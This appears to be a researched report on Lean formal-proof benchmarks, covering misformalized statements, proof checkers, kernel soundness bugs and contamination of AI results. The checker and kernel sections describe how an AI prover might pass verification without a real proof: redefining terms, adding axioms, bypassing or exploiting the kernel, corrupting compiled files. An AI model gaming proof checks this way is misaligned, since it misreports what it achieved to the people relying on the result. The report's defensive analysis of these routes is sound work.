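| `FC100OpenSet2` | Open research problems | Chosen for mathematical impact and confidence in the Lean statement |

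The random subsets are better for estimating how a system would do on the whole collection. Their statements are also fairly varied, with the 100 open ones coming from 88 files and 19 subject areas. The chosen subsets make individual successes more meaningful, but a solve rate on them doesn't predict the rate on the rest of the collection.

Each subset keeps the same 100 problems in later releases, but a problem's wording or label may change. A complete report of a result therefore names both the subset and the release, as in `FC100SolvedSet1@bench-v1-lean4.27.0`.

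### Results on the first solved subset

Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the statements in `FC100SolvedSet1` without tools, averaged over ten runs, and 68% with tools in a single run. The testers hid any existing proofs of the 100 statements in both cases.

AlphaProof averaged 43.1% with 1,000 simulations per problem and 48.7% with 16,000. Each attempt took about three minutes on one of Google's AI chips with 1,000 simulations, and 48 minutes with 16,000. These runs left out a component that continues to train the model while it works on a problem, so the scores may underestimate the full system.

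AlphaProof Nexus reached 66% at up to $100 per problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes its basic form, in which several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work on the proof independently. The two-point difference from Claude Opus 5 with tools is well within statistical error, so a general-purpose model with ordinary Lean tools did about as well here as a system built for finding proofs.

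Only 50 of the subset's 100 statements are research theorems, so the word "Solved" in its name can mislead. The rest are 34 tests, nine API statements and seven textbook results, which can be much easier. In May 2026 the repository had or linked to proofs for 84% of its test statements and 90% of its API statements, compared with 17% of its solved research problems.

Claude Opus 5 scored 68%, but it may have proved as few as 18 of the 50 research theorems, since the other 50 successes could all be supporting statements. Without tools it scored 38.6%, which could come entirely from supporting statements. `FC100SolvedSet2` should be a better test of research-level formalization because it leaves out supporting statements and theorems that already had formal proofs.

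### What happened to the first open subset

The 100 statements in `FC100OpenSet1` started at 0% solved by definition, because the maintainers label a problem as solved if they know of a solution. They have since moved 17 from open to solved. A statement changes category when it has an accepted solution, whether or not the solution is in Lean, and the maintainers link to a formal proof if there is one. If a proof only exploits a mistake in the Lean statement, it doesn't count, and the maintainers correct the statement.

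The 17 statements remain in the subset, so its name no longer describes all of its contents. The label records that a problem has a solution, whether a person or a machine found it, and could also change because of a solution that experts had overlooked. The 17% is therefore not the score of any AI system. A new system's results on the 17 solved statements and the 83 open ones should be reported separately, because published solutions may have helped it with the solved ones.

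Because the subset is a random sample, its 17 changes give a rough 95% range of 9.5% to 24.5% for the share of all open statements in that release that have changed category. This is a high rate over a short period for problems that supposedly nobody could solve.

Part of the explanation may be that some of the problems were easy. Firsching warned at the launch that Lean's `decide` tactic, which settles a claim by direct computation, could prove some of the open variants. A special case written down while formalizing a famous conjecture may have received little attention.

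The open statements in each new release are those still unsolved from earlier releases and any that contributors have added. *Formal Conjectures* predicts that successive versions will become harder as a result. The remaining old problems are likely to be harder on average, since the easiest tend to be solved first, but the difficulty of the new ones depends on what contributors choose. The paper also describes the open problems as free of contamination, which can be true of a problem only until someone publishes a solution.

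### New discoveries and announced results

Besides measuring AI systems, the collection gives them research problems to work on. Firsching describes it as a slow way for mathematicians to communicate with provers, in which a mathematician adds a conjecture once and every AI developer who uses the collection can attempt it. In an early result, AlphaProof disproved a remark attached to Erdős problem 730, which is about pairs of numbers n and m whose central binomial coefficients have the same prime factors. Its counterexample was the pair 10,003 and 10,005. AlphaProof Nexus later resolved nine of 353 formalized Erdős problems and 44 OEIS conjectures, according to Aarhus University.

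The collection has also helped to confirm results announced elsewhere. Someone who writes both a Lean statement and its proof may make the same mistake in each. With the collection, readers can check the proof against an independent statement that other mathematicians have written and reviewed. *Formal Conjectures* reports three prominent cases.

The first is the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps from lists of n numbers to lists of n numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of Claude Fable. As Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains, the counterexample sends several points to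 the same place, so it can't have an inverse.

Adding further coordinates and leaving them unchanged turns this map into a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture therefore needs two statements, a solved one for dimensions three and above and an open one for dimension two. This is why the collection counts statements rather than problems. Lean proofs appeared on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also checks the map in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, so the result doesn't depend on Lean's kernel alone.

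The second case is the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Such a structure would give each small region of the sphere three complex coordinates, with complex-differentiable changes of coordinates where regions overlap. In 2026, Alpöge presented an AI-generated proof that the structure exists. According to nLab's *6-sphere*, Alexeev then reported verifying the proof in Lean.

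The third concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is whether smooth solutions in three dimensions always exist or can break down. OpenAI's 2026 result is about the version in which an external force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI published the Lean proof in its own repository. The collection keeps the forced and unforced versions separate, so a proof of one doesn't change the label of the other.

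## Whether an accepted proof settles the intended problem

A benchmark can record a conjecture as settled when it isn't. The Lean statement may differ from what the mathematician meant, which is called misformalization, or the submission may not prove the Lean statement because it changes a definition, adds an axiom or exploits a bug in Lean. Checking programs catch nearly all changed definitions and extra axioms, and the Lean developers fix kernel bugs quickly. Misformalization is harder to catch because the intended problem exists only in ordinary language, and no program can reliably compare it with the Lean version.

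### The Erdős–Straus conjecture with the wrong division

Suppose a contributor states the Erdős–Straus conjecture without marking the 4 in 4/n as a rational number, so that Lean drops the remainders. The statement still compiles and looks almost the same, but it now has a short proof:

```
theorem erdos_242_wrong (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
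  by_cases h : 4 < n
  · exact ⟨2, 3, 4, by simp [Nat.div_eq_of_lt h]⟩
  · obtain rfl | rfl : n = 3 ∨ n = 4 := by omega
    · exact ⟨1, 2, 3, by norm_num⟩
    · exact ⟨1, 2, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

If n is greater than 4, then 4/n is 0, and the choice 2, 3, 4 works because 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The only other cases are n = 3 and n = 4, where 4/n is 1 and the choice 1, 2, 3 works because 1 = 1 + 0 + 0. Every step is correct, so the kernel accepts the proof, and a benchmark with this statement would count a famous open problem as solved.

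A mistake in formalizing a true theorem can also produce a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could solve this problem in a benchmark that accepts only proofs, but it would be easy to solve in one that also accepts disproofs. More kinds of mistake can therefore lead to undeserved credit in the prove-or-disprove format.

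### Where the mistakes come from

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* had fixed 291 misformalizations by November 2026. They classify each one by whether it came from the translation into Lean, something the informal problem left unstated, or an error in the informal problem itself.

| Origin | Type of mistake | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a missing hypothesis or a wrong "for all" | 140 (48%) | A statement fixed a graph's set of vertices in advance, although the problem leaves it open |
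| Translation | Semantic: overlooking how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 (35%) | A condition on a polynomial's coefficients also covered the zeros above its degree |
| Translation | Syntactic: overlooking how Lean reads an expression | 9 (3%) | A bracket in the wrong place changed what a limit applied to |
| Unstated detail | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | A question meant for large N covered every N |
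| Informal problem | Reporting: the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "At most" a certain number of colours became "exactly" that number |
| Informal problem | Mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős problem 728 |

The missing marking in the Erdős–Straus example would be a semantic mistake. The polynomial mistake was also semantic. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

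About 87% of the fixed mistakes arose in translation. A Lean expert can often find these by comparing the code with the informal text, whereas finding the others usually requires knowledge of the problem's field. The counts include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so those that only a specialist would recognise are probably more common than the table suggests.

### Erdős problems 728 and 978

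If a + b = n, then a!b! always divides n!. Problem 728 is about how far a + b can exceed n while a!b! still divides n!(a + b − n)!. As originally worded, the problem was whether, for any positive constants ε and C, there are a, b and n that satisfy this condition with a, b > εn and a + b > n + C log n.

Read literally, the question is easy. Take n = 1, a = k and b = k + 1 for a large number k. Then a + b − n = 2k, and (2k)!/(k!(k + 1)!) is a Catalan number, which is always whole. With k = 3, for example, 3! × 4! = 144 divides 6! = 720. Since log 1 = 0, the two size conditions hold once k is large enough. Erdős was interested in cases where a + b is only slightly larger than n, so the corrected Lean statement adds an upper bound of n + C′ log n, for any constant C′ greater than C. This rules out n = 1, because a + b would have to be less than 1. The correction also restricts ε to small values,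 since a and b can't both be much larger than n/2 if their sum is close to n.

Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions. When k = 3, a (k − 2)-power-free value has no prime factors, so it must be 1 or −1, and a cubic polynomial takes these values only finitely often. The answer is also trivially no if, for some prime p, p^(k−2) divides every value of f. The revised problem requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p some value of f is not divisible by p^(k−2). In both problems, formalization also improved the informal statement.

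Some informal problems have several reasonable readings. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. This share may keep fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians also define upper and lower densities. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the version with exact density and proved the one with upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. Adamczewski and Bloom count this among the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved. Those nine belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. Two of the seven are still open because the system resolved only some parts or a variant.

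### Review, test lemmas and automated attempts

Every contribution to Formal Conjectures must pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Before the 2025 launch, Mathlib maintainers and other experts audited the first set of problems. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare statements with their sources. FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its 68 statements from this collection. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each one.

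Human review becomes difficult when a statement depends on a lot of new code. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in any definition in that code could make the Lean statement differ from the conjecture.

The collection's test statements can reveal such mistakes. For instance, no one could have proved that 1 + x qualifies under the faulty definition of odd coefficients. Tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection, and nearly all of them have proofs.

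Tests have to cover what should be false as well as what should be true. Testing the equation 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 would not have revealed the mistake in the Erdős–Straus example, because with natural-number division it becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, which is true. A test that 4/5 is not equal to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 would have failed and exposed the error.

The maintainers also run AlphaProof regularly on the whole collection, and most of the proofs and disproofs it finds reveal misformalizations. For example, it found a trivial solution to a draft statement of Erdős problem 918, which concerns infinite graphs whose smaller subgraphs need few colours. The draft followed a 1969 paper that required these subgraphs to need exactly a certain infinite number of colours, while a 1968 paper had said "at most" that number.

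### An audit of 100 statements

After the first release, the maintainers audited all 100 statements in `FC100SolvedSet1`, the random sample of statements not labelled open. They combined corrections already made in the repository with manual and AI-assisted checks, and found 14 statements that did not match their informal versions. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

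The impossible and weakened statements have little effect on scores. The four impossible ones reduce the highest possible score to 96%. Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools proved 68 of the 100 statements. Leaving out the impossible and weakened ones would give it between 65 and 68 out of 93, or 70% to 73%. All systems attempted the same statements, so the ranking is unlikely to change much either.

The 14% is a minimum, since the auditors may have missed some mistakes. Because the sample is random, it also gives a rough 95% range of 7% to 21% for the share of all non-open statements in that release that contain such mistakes.

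Poiroux and colleagues report that about 30% of the formalizations in ProofNet, an older set of undergraduate theorems, are inaccurate. The newer collection was not necessarily made more carefully, since an audit's result depends on how strictly the auditors judge small differences, and half of the 100 audited statements were supporting material, much of it simple.

The record score on miniF2F is 243 out of 244, so at most one statement in the version used for that record can be impossible to prove. The score doesn't show how many statements are easier than intended, because a system gets full credit for proving those. The rise in scores after Ospanov's corrections doesn't give the benchmark's error rate either.

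### Why open problems are most exposed

Proving a formal statement also helps test whether it says what was intended. If a contributor accidentally writes a false version of a known theorem, attempts to formalize its proof will fail and somebody will look for the reason. If the version is too easy, a three-line proof of a theorem that takes ten pages in a textbook will look suspicious. Xena notes that the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that no one seems to have checked all of them carefully. In Xena's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom Math's system proved it. Open problems such as the Hodge conjecture have no known proof, so their formal statements can't yet be tested this way.

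Open problems are also rarely solved, so spurious successes can make up a large share of all successes. Suppose a set of 100 statements has the same faults as the audited sample, with four impossible to prove, three too easy, and 93 at least as hard as intended.

| | Known theorems | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed solve rate on the 93 statements | 70% | 3% |
| Genuine successes | about 65 | about 3 |
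| Spurious successes from statements that are too easy | up to 3 | up to 3 |
| Share of successes that are spurious | up to 4% | up to about 50% |

If the benchmark accepts disproofs and the four impossible statements are false, up to seven successes could be spurious and only about three genuine. These figures are illustrative because the audit did not cover open statements, whose error rate may differ. They still explain why most of AlphaProof's successes turn out to involve misformalized statements, and why the maintainers inspect every accepted proof of an open conjecture.

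Benchmark builders can reduce the risk by choosing problems that are simple to state. Most of the 492 conjectures in OEIS Open involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. Human reviewers found no misformalizations among the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus resolved, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7% among resolved conjectures.

Adamczewski used the statements without checking them again and thinks at least some are probably wrong. He argues that the benchmark is still useful for comparing language models, because faulty statements are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a model that scores 30% may have settled less than 30% of the intended conjectures, since faulty statements are probably easier and would make up a larger share of the successes than of the whole set.

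A misformalization doesn't always invalidate a result. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 originally included an unintended extra assumption, which could have made the problem easier. Aristotle's proof never used that assumption, so it also proved the version without the assumption.

### Papers that come with Lean code

Outside benchmarks, a Lean proof often accompanies a paper but may not cover the paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 of its results in October 2026. Xena reports that in around 38 of these (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, the main Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily believe Lean had confirmed the full conjecture.

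A Lean proof may prove the same theorem as a written proof but use a different argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. An AI system translating a flawed argument can repair or replace it until Lean accepts the result, so a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The theorem itself doesn't depend on the written proof, and OpenAI's Lean statement matches the one already in Formal Conjectures except for features such as notation and labels.

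Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Therefore, no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. The result concerns the hardest cases and does not show how often translations go wrong in practice.

### What SafeVerify and Comparator check

Once the statement is fixed, a benchmark must check that the submission proves it. For a mathematician's own work, it is usually enough that Lean compiles the file without errors and reports that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may find a way to pass the check without proving the statement.

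SafeVerify and Comparator are two programs for this purpose. Each takes a trusted file with the benchmark's statement and an untrusted file with the submission, and accepts the submission only if it passes three checks:

- **The statement and its definitions are identical to the trusted ones.** Otherwise a submission could leave the wording of a theorem about primes unchanged but redefine "prime" so that the theorem becomes trivial.
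- **The proof uses only the three standard axioms.** This excludes `sorry` and any axiom that simply assumes the result.
- **The kernel accepts the proof when the checker replays it from the beginning.** Lean lets users write programs that extend it, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. A replay catches this.

The rule about axioms also excludes some correct proofs. Lean can run a long calculation as a compiled program and accept the result, which is much faster than running it in the kernel. This requires an additional axiom, because a compiler bug could then make a false theorem provable. A solver whose proof needs a large calculation has to put the calculation into a form the kernel can check.

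Lean can run arbitrary code from a file while compiling it, so a submission could in principle change the trusted statement or interfere with the checker. OEIS Open therefore uses three isolated environments with no network access. The AI agent writes its proof in the first, a clean copy of Lean compiles it in the second, and SafeVerify examines the result in the third. Only the agent's Lean source code leaves the first environment, so an agent gains nothing by altering its own copy of Mathlib.

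*SafeVerify* leaves this isolation to the user, according to its documentation. Comparator, which the Lean Focused Research Organization developed for AI competitions, itself builds both files in a restricted environment. According to the documentation for *Comparator*, it also exports the proofs to a separate format and checks those rather than loading Lean's compiled files directly, because a sophisticated attacker could corrupt the compiled files. A January 2026 message in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, mentions newly discovered flaws that affected SafeVerify but not Comparator.

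Neither program can detect an answer that merely repeats the question, so Comparator's documentation calls for an additional check when the solver must supply a definition.

Users of Comparator still have to trust the statement in the benchmark's own file, the restricted environment, Comparator's code and Lean's kernel.

### A score of 147 or 144 out of 492

The choice of checker can change a score. When checked with SafeVerify, Claude Opus 4.8's submissions resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures in OEIS Open. Adamczewski then rechecked all of the submissions with Comparator. Comparator rejected solutions that SafeVerify had accepted for five conjectures, but accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it reached its resource limits. The total fell to 144, and the score fell from 30% to 29%.

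This difference is much smaller than the score's standard error of about two percentage points, so it hardly affects any conclusion about the model. But the five rejected solutions were 3.4% of the original successes. In all five cases, the Lean formalization of the conjecture had what Adamczewski calls an unusual defect, so the second check also exposed faults in the benchmark's statements. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions.

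### Trust in the kernel

Comparator can't reject a false proof if the kernel accepts it, and in July 2026 the kernel accepted one. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI's help, that contained no `sorry`. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel's code. Lean's underlying logic was sound, but the bug let users prove any statement. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The release notes for the corrected version, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), confirm that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator.

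Kumar's false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel that many people use for a second check. That version had an unrelated bug, which the developers had since fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on proof assistants, doubts that checking proofs with a second kernel is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares it to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

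De Moura takes the opposite view, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. He also reports that a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, but it is not always enough. Notes in the Lean Language Reference on later fixes describe another false proof that both kernels accepted. An AI system that can study the code of both kernels may find weaknesses in each.

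Lean's developers have since added four more kernels to Lean, and a single command that checks a project with all of them, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A mistake in the compiler or other software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

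Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so checking a typical benchmark proof of a few hundred lines takes almost no time. Benchmark builders who keep the accepted proofs can therefore recheck them all whenever someone fixes a kernel bug. This is especially useful for obscure problems, because a false disproof of a little-known conjecture about an integer sequence could remain in a benchmark's results for a long time, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention.

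## How solutions leak into a benchmark

A correct proof of the intended statement is weak evidence of ability if the system already had access to the solution. Contamination means that a system's training data, or a source it can consult, contains material that reveals a problem's solution. The degree of contamination varies, because some material leaves the system with much more work to do than other material.

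| What was available | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|
| A Lean proof of the statement | Copy it, or adapt it to another version of Lean |
| A proof in ordinary language | Translate it into Lean and fill in the omitted steps |
| A published solution to a problem that a catalogue lists as open | Recognise that it solves the problem, then translate it |
| Only the key technique | See that the technique applies and work out the details |
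| A new library theorem that does most of the work | Prove what remains |

### Existing proofs of solved problems

Models could copy Lean proofs for a growing part of the Formal Conjectures collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that 17% of the collection's solved research statements had a known formal proof in May 2026 and 42% did in November. The repository itself contained proofs for 98% of the statements that test or develop definitions.

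The maintainers hid existing proofs when they tested models on `FC100SolvedSet1`, but those proofs could have been in the models' training data. Some of Claude Opus 5's 68 successes could therefore have come from memorized Lean code. `FC100SolvedSet2` left out theorems with formal proofs, so it avoids this problem until somebody publishes a formal proof of one of its theorems.

For the other 58% of solved research statements, the maintainers know only of informal proofs. It matters less if a model has memorized one of these, because the statements are meant to test translating a proof into Lean rather than discovering one.

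### Problems that only looked open

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open in Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, though many people took them for new proofs. The literature search was useful, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could have proved the results.

The mistake was easy to make because of what "open" means. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the label roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. The episode drew attention to the catalogue, and Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to its problems. Several results that people announced as new later turned out to have precedents.

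Problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, is the best-known case. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto posted a proof early on Christmas Day 2025. He and Liam Price had obtained it from GPT-5.2 and believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

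Problem 397 has a simple counterexample, which a Google DeepMind system found first and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found later. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of research journals would have missed the test problem, but it could easily have been in the training data of a model trained on competition problems. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised they were answering a question of Erdős.

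A Lean proof doesn't help with any of this, because the kernel checks whether a proof is valid and not whether it is new.

### The study of 700 problems

Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems the catalogue then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary language. An AI verifier discarded most of them, and mathematicians examined the rest.

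| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Answers that were new, at least in part | 4 |

The other 50 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Proofs of misformalized statements are the formal equivalent.

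Of the 13 answers to the intended problems, nine were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia had found the published solution. In the other four it produced its own argument, and people later found an earlier published one. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken these four solutions directly from the published versions. They acknowledge that it could still have absorbed the ideas in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

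The nine problems were about 1% of the 700 but accounted for 69% of the correct answers. When genuine successes are rare, a few wrong labels can account for most of the apparent ones, as can a few misformalized statements. A benchmark that relied on the labels would have reported 13 newly solved problems, more than three times the real number.

Even the count of four new solutions may be too high. It was once nine, and it fell as experts found more of the older literature. None of the reductions came from a mistake in the mathematics. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took longer than any other step, and nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists. The count of 13 correct answers, however, is a minimum, because people didn't examine the 488 answers that the AI verifier rejected.

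Feng and colleagues concluded that the solved problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts thought none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself. This was a fair description of AI results at the time, but not of later ones such as the unit distance conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this conjecture and two other Erdős problems that AI has since solved were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. A forgotten solution is much less likely when many specialists have been looking for one, so choosing well-known problems both reduces this kind of contamination and makes the benchmark harder.

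### Known techniques and new library theorems

After their mistake with problem 333, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro on problem 728, the question about factorials whose original wording allowed trivial answers. They had a solution by 4 January 2026, and Aristotle confirmed it in Lean. Nobody found an earlier proof, but Barreto, who also worked on the 700-problem study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. It appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who later explored the solution in a paper.

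A solution that uses known techniques is still valid, but it shows less about originality. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652, one of its four new solutions, follows immediately from published theorems. Its proof for Problem 1051 uses a classical criterion for irrationality, but Feng and colleagues know of no earlier argument that the proof follows. A benchmark score counts each as one solved problem.

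A new Mathlib theorem can also supply part of a solution. AutoformBench, for example, includes the task of proving the Nagell–Lutz theorem on elliptic curves because Mathlib doesn't contain it. If a later version of Mathlib included the theorem, an agent using that version could solve the task in about one line, and its score would rise without any improvement in the model.

Snapshots with a fixed version of Mathlib, like those of Formal Conjectures, keep theorems added to Mathlib later out of the test, but a model could still learn their proofs in training and rewrite them for the older library.

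### From "zero-contamination" to a weaker claim

An earlier version of *Formal Conjectures* called its set of open problems "zero-contamination". The November 2026 version drops the phrase and says only that no complete solution is known while a conjecture remains open. It acknowledges that models may have read partial results and informal discussions, that new proofs will eventually enter training data, and that a problem labelled open may already have a published solution.

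Even the collection's own test set, `FC100OpenSet1`, contained wrong labels. The maintainers have moved 17 of its statements from open to solved. Of these, 13 now have a formal proof, one follows from a newly settled conjecture, and three had already been settled in the literature without the maintainers' knowledge. At least 3% of the sample was therefore mislabelled.

The mislabelling didn't affect the first results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of the 100 statements, including those three, in runs with modest budgets. An obscure published solution therefore doesn't always help a model.

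The new version still describes the first accepted proof of an open conjecture as an uncontaminated sign of success. That claim is too strong given the version's own list of limitations, because the first proof Lean accepts could be a translation of an overlooked paper.

### Altering the problems

Several groups have tested provers on altered problems to look for memorization. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports results on its 488 variants of the miniF2F test statements, with 32 attempts per problem. All five provers in the comparison did worse on the variants, including these three:

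| Prover | Original miniF2F | Variants | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion parameters | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |

These drops are too small to suggest that the provers relied mainly on memorized proofs, and they may not come from memorization at all. An AI model generated the variants, and the checks that *Pythagoras-Prover* describes test whether each one is a well-formed theorem statement, so a false statement could pass them. If 5% of the variants were false or much harder than the originals, that alone could explain the drops. None of the three drops is statistically significant if one treats the two sets of problems as independent samples.

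Rewording a statement without changing its mathematical content avoids the risk of making it false. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) did this in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, for example by reordering assumptions or rearranging an equation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved some theorems almost every time in one form and almost never in another.

If a prover's success rate changes when problems are reworded, the prover depends on the wording, but this doesn't establish that it has memorized a solution. A prover that is only sensitive to wording should do better on some rewrites than on the published wording, and worse on others. If it consistently does best on the published wording, memorization is more likely, although that wording may also be the most natural.

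In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts reformulate 30 undergraduate and graduate problems. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle. The reformulated version is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the reformulated versions. But the sample is small and the scores were low. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 22% of the whole benchmark, and at that rate would solve only about seven of the 30 originals. The reformulated triangle problem also requires an extra step, linking weighted averages to convex sets, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models had memorized the original.

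Developers can also train models for this kind of test. *EvolProver* (2025) describes Ineq-Comp, a set of inequalities altered by simple operations such as duplicating variables. People can easily solve the altered problems, but provers often fail on them even after solving the originals. Training on systematically varied problems raised the ratio of EvolProver's score on the altered problems to its score on the originals by about 31 percentage points. A good score on variants can therefore come from practice with variants, and the model may still have seen the original problems.

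### OpenFrontiers and the test of rediscovery

A solution that first appeared after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, used this fact to test whether a model can rediscover a solution without seeing the published one. They stated in Lean 110 research problems that remained open into 2026 and for which they have since located a solution, along with 90 that are still open.

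Checking when a problem was solved is not enough to exclude contamination, because a company could train a new model on its older model's proofs before publishing them. An AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems, and OpenAI's models were involved in 46 of these. Yao and colleagues therefore report a separate score for each model that leaves out problems solved before its training cutoff and problems solved by the same developer's AI. For open-weight models without a published cutoff, they use the release date.

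The problem files can also reveal answers. At least 35 of the original files in Formal Conjectures recorded the answer to a problem in the test, so Yao and colleagues kept these files out of the models' workspace. In 47 of their own files, they also rewrote comments that hinted at a solution.

Seven agents attempted 40 solved and ten open problems, with three hours for each attempt. They worked under three conditions: no search (closed-book), search limited to material public before 6 January 2026, and live web search. Only a Lean proof that passed two independent checkers counted. The table gives results on the 40 solved problems from runs in which the test software resumed any agent's session that stopped early.

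| Agent | Closed-book | Closed-book, after exclusions | Search of older material | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 0 | 2 |

Web access made by far the largest difference. Across all runs, with or without resumed sessions, the agents produced 181 accepted proofs with the live web, and in 167 of these cases they had opened a page containing a solution. Searching older material made no consistent difference. When the agents had no access to the solutions, most of their successes came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions.

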